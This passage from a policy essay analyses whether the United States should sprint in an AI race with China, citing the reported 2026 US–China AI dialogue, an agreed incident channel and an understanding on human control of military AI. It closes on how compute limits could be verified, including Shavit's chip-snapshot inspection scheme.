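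A sprint could also make a peaceful rival start racing. If *r* is the chance of that, the expected harm from provoking the rival is (1 − *p*) × *r* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, because the sprint would still prevent part of the harm. The expected benefit is *p* × *q* × *L*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at one half, the benefit is 0.05*L* and the harm is 0.45*rL*. The sprint therefore makes things worse if *r* is above about 11 per cent, however large *L* is, because *L* appears on both sides. This somewhat overstates the harm, because a provoked rival starts late, but it shows why enormous stakes alone don't settle whether to sprint.

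But if a sprint would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, even a high chance of provoking the rival doesn't cancel the benefit. People who favour a sprint therefore need to show above all that it would work. Sakharov's testimony about Stalin supports them on provocation, since a sprint can't provoke a rival that will race anyway. Flyorov's letter is evidence against them, although Soviet spies already knew of the British work on a bomb and Stalin might have started a bomb project without the letter.

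Governments can also take steps short of a sprint, such as protecting laboratories from theft, restricting chips and testing models, all of which would be useful whether or not China is racing. They can also find out more before deciding. In the close case above, where *p* is 10 per cent and *C* is nine times *S*, sprinting and not sprinting each have an expected cost of 0.9*S*, or nine-tenths of the cost of a needless sprint. Perfect knowledge of the rival would remove that cost, so it would be worth up to that amount if it came in time to act on.

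### What a winner would do with a year

The size of *L* also depends on what a lead is good for. In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. He supposes that Xi would declare a national emergency and start racing in earnest, leaving the United States about a year as the only country with millions of AI workers. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. He doubts that anyone has chosen among these, and he does not accept "ask the AGIs" as a plan, because AGIs can't help if the only plans that would work are ones the government would refuse to carry out.

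He compares this with the atomic bomb. Bombing Moscow would have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. The monopoly lasted four years, longer than any lead now expected in AI. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and went on to build its own bomb.

In his call for pacing, Amodei proposes using the lead to buy time for safety research. A year would be useful for that, but the winner would have to slow down just when its rival has the most reason to speed up. AI could also widen its owner's lead by improving itself, in which case the monopoly might last longer than a year.

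Gwern aimed his question at Americans who want to race, but it also applies to their fear of losing. If a one-year lead would be of little lasting use to Washington, the same might be true for Beijing, and *L* would be smaller than these Americans assume. They can reply that Beijing would be more willing to use its lead for attacks. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because evidence that China wants to lead in AI does not show what it would do with a one-year lead.

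### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing could reduce their uncertainty by talking. During Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of that dialogue took place as part of trade talks in September. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

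At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The differences are that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing used "AI" and promised it "in" November.

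On 10 November Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue.

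The most specific result was an understanding that a human should always be involved in launching major military operations. This covers much more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say what "involved" should require of a commander who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that by the end of November neither side had explained how the understanding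 would work.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). By December, the two governments had an incident channel agreed in principle, a spoken understanding about weapons and a promise of rules, but neither could tell from these whether the other was racing.

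### What each side could verify

Two 1972 agreements show how much arms control depends on verification. The first American–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers, which satellites could count, and both sides largely kept to it. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. Some facts about AI can be observed from outside, like launchers, while others are easier to hide, like work in a sealed laboratory.

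| Fact | How the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What a published model can do | Download it and run tests | Better models that the developer keeps back |
| How many large data centres a country has | Satellite images, power supplies, chip sales | Small sites and chips rented abroad |
| What the chips are computing | Inspectors with access to chips and training records | Chips that nobody declared |
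| Whether the incident channel works | Regular test calls | Incidents that a government chooses not to report |
| Whether people control military AI | Joint exercises, explanations of command procedures | Software that its owner can change in minutes |

The third row matters most for a promise to slow down, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much the same from above as one serving customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would then check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records.

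Inspectors would not need a large sample. If a secret training run used 1 per cent of a country's declared chips and they picked 300 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip from the run, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. For a run that used 0.1 per cent, they would need to pick about 3,000. The calculation fails if the run uses undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onwards. Smuggled and secretly rented chips would make that harder in China, and American companies would probably object to foreign inspectors in their data centres.

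Neither government has announced anything close to this. They could start with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described by running the same tests on the same two published models, one American and one Chinese, and comparing results. This would show whether they measure dangerous abilities the same way, which they would need to know before agreeing on a limit, and it would not reveal secret models or plans. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
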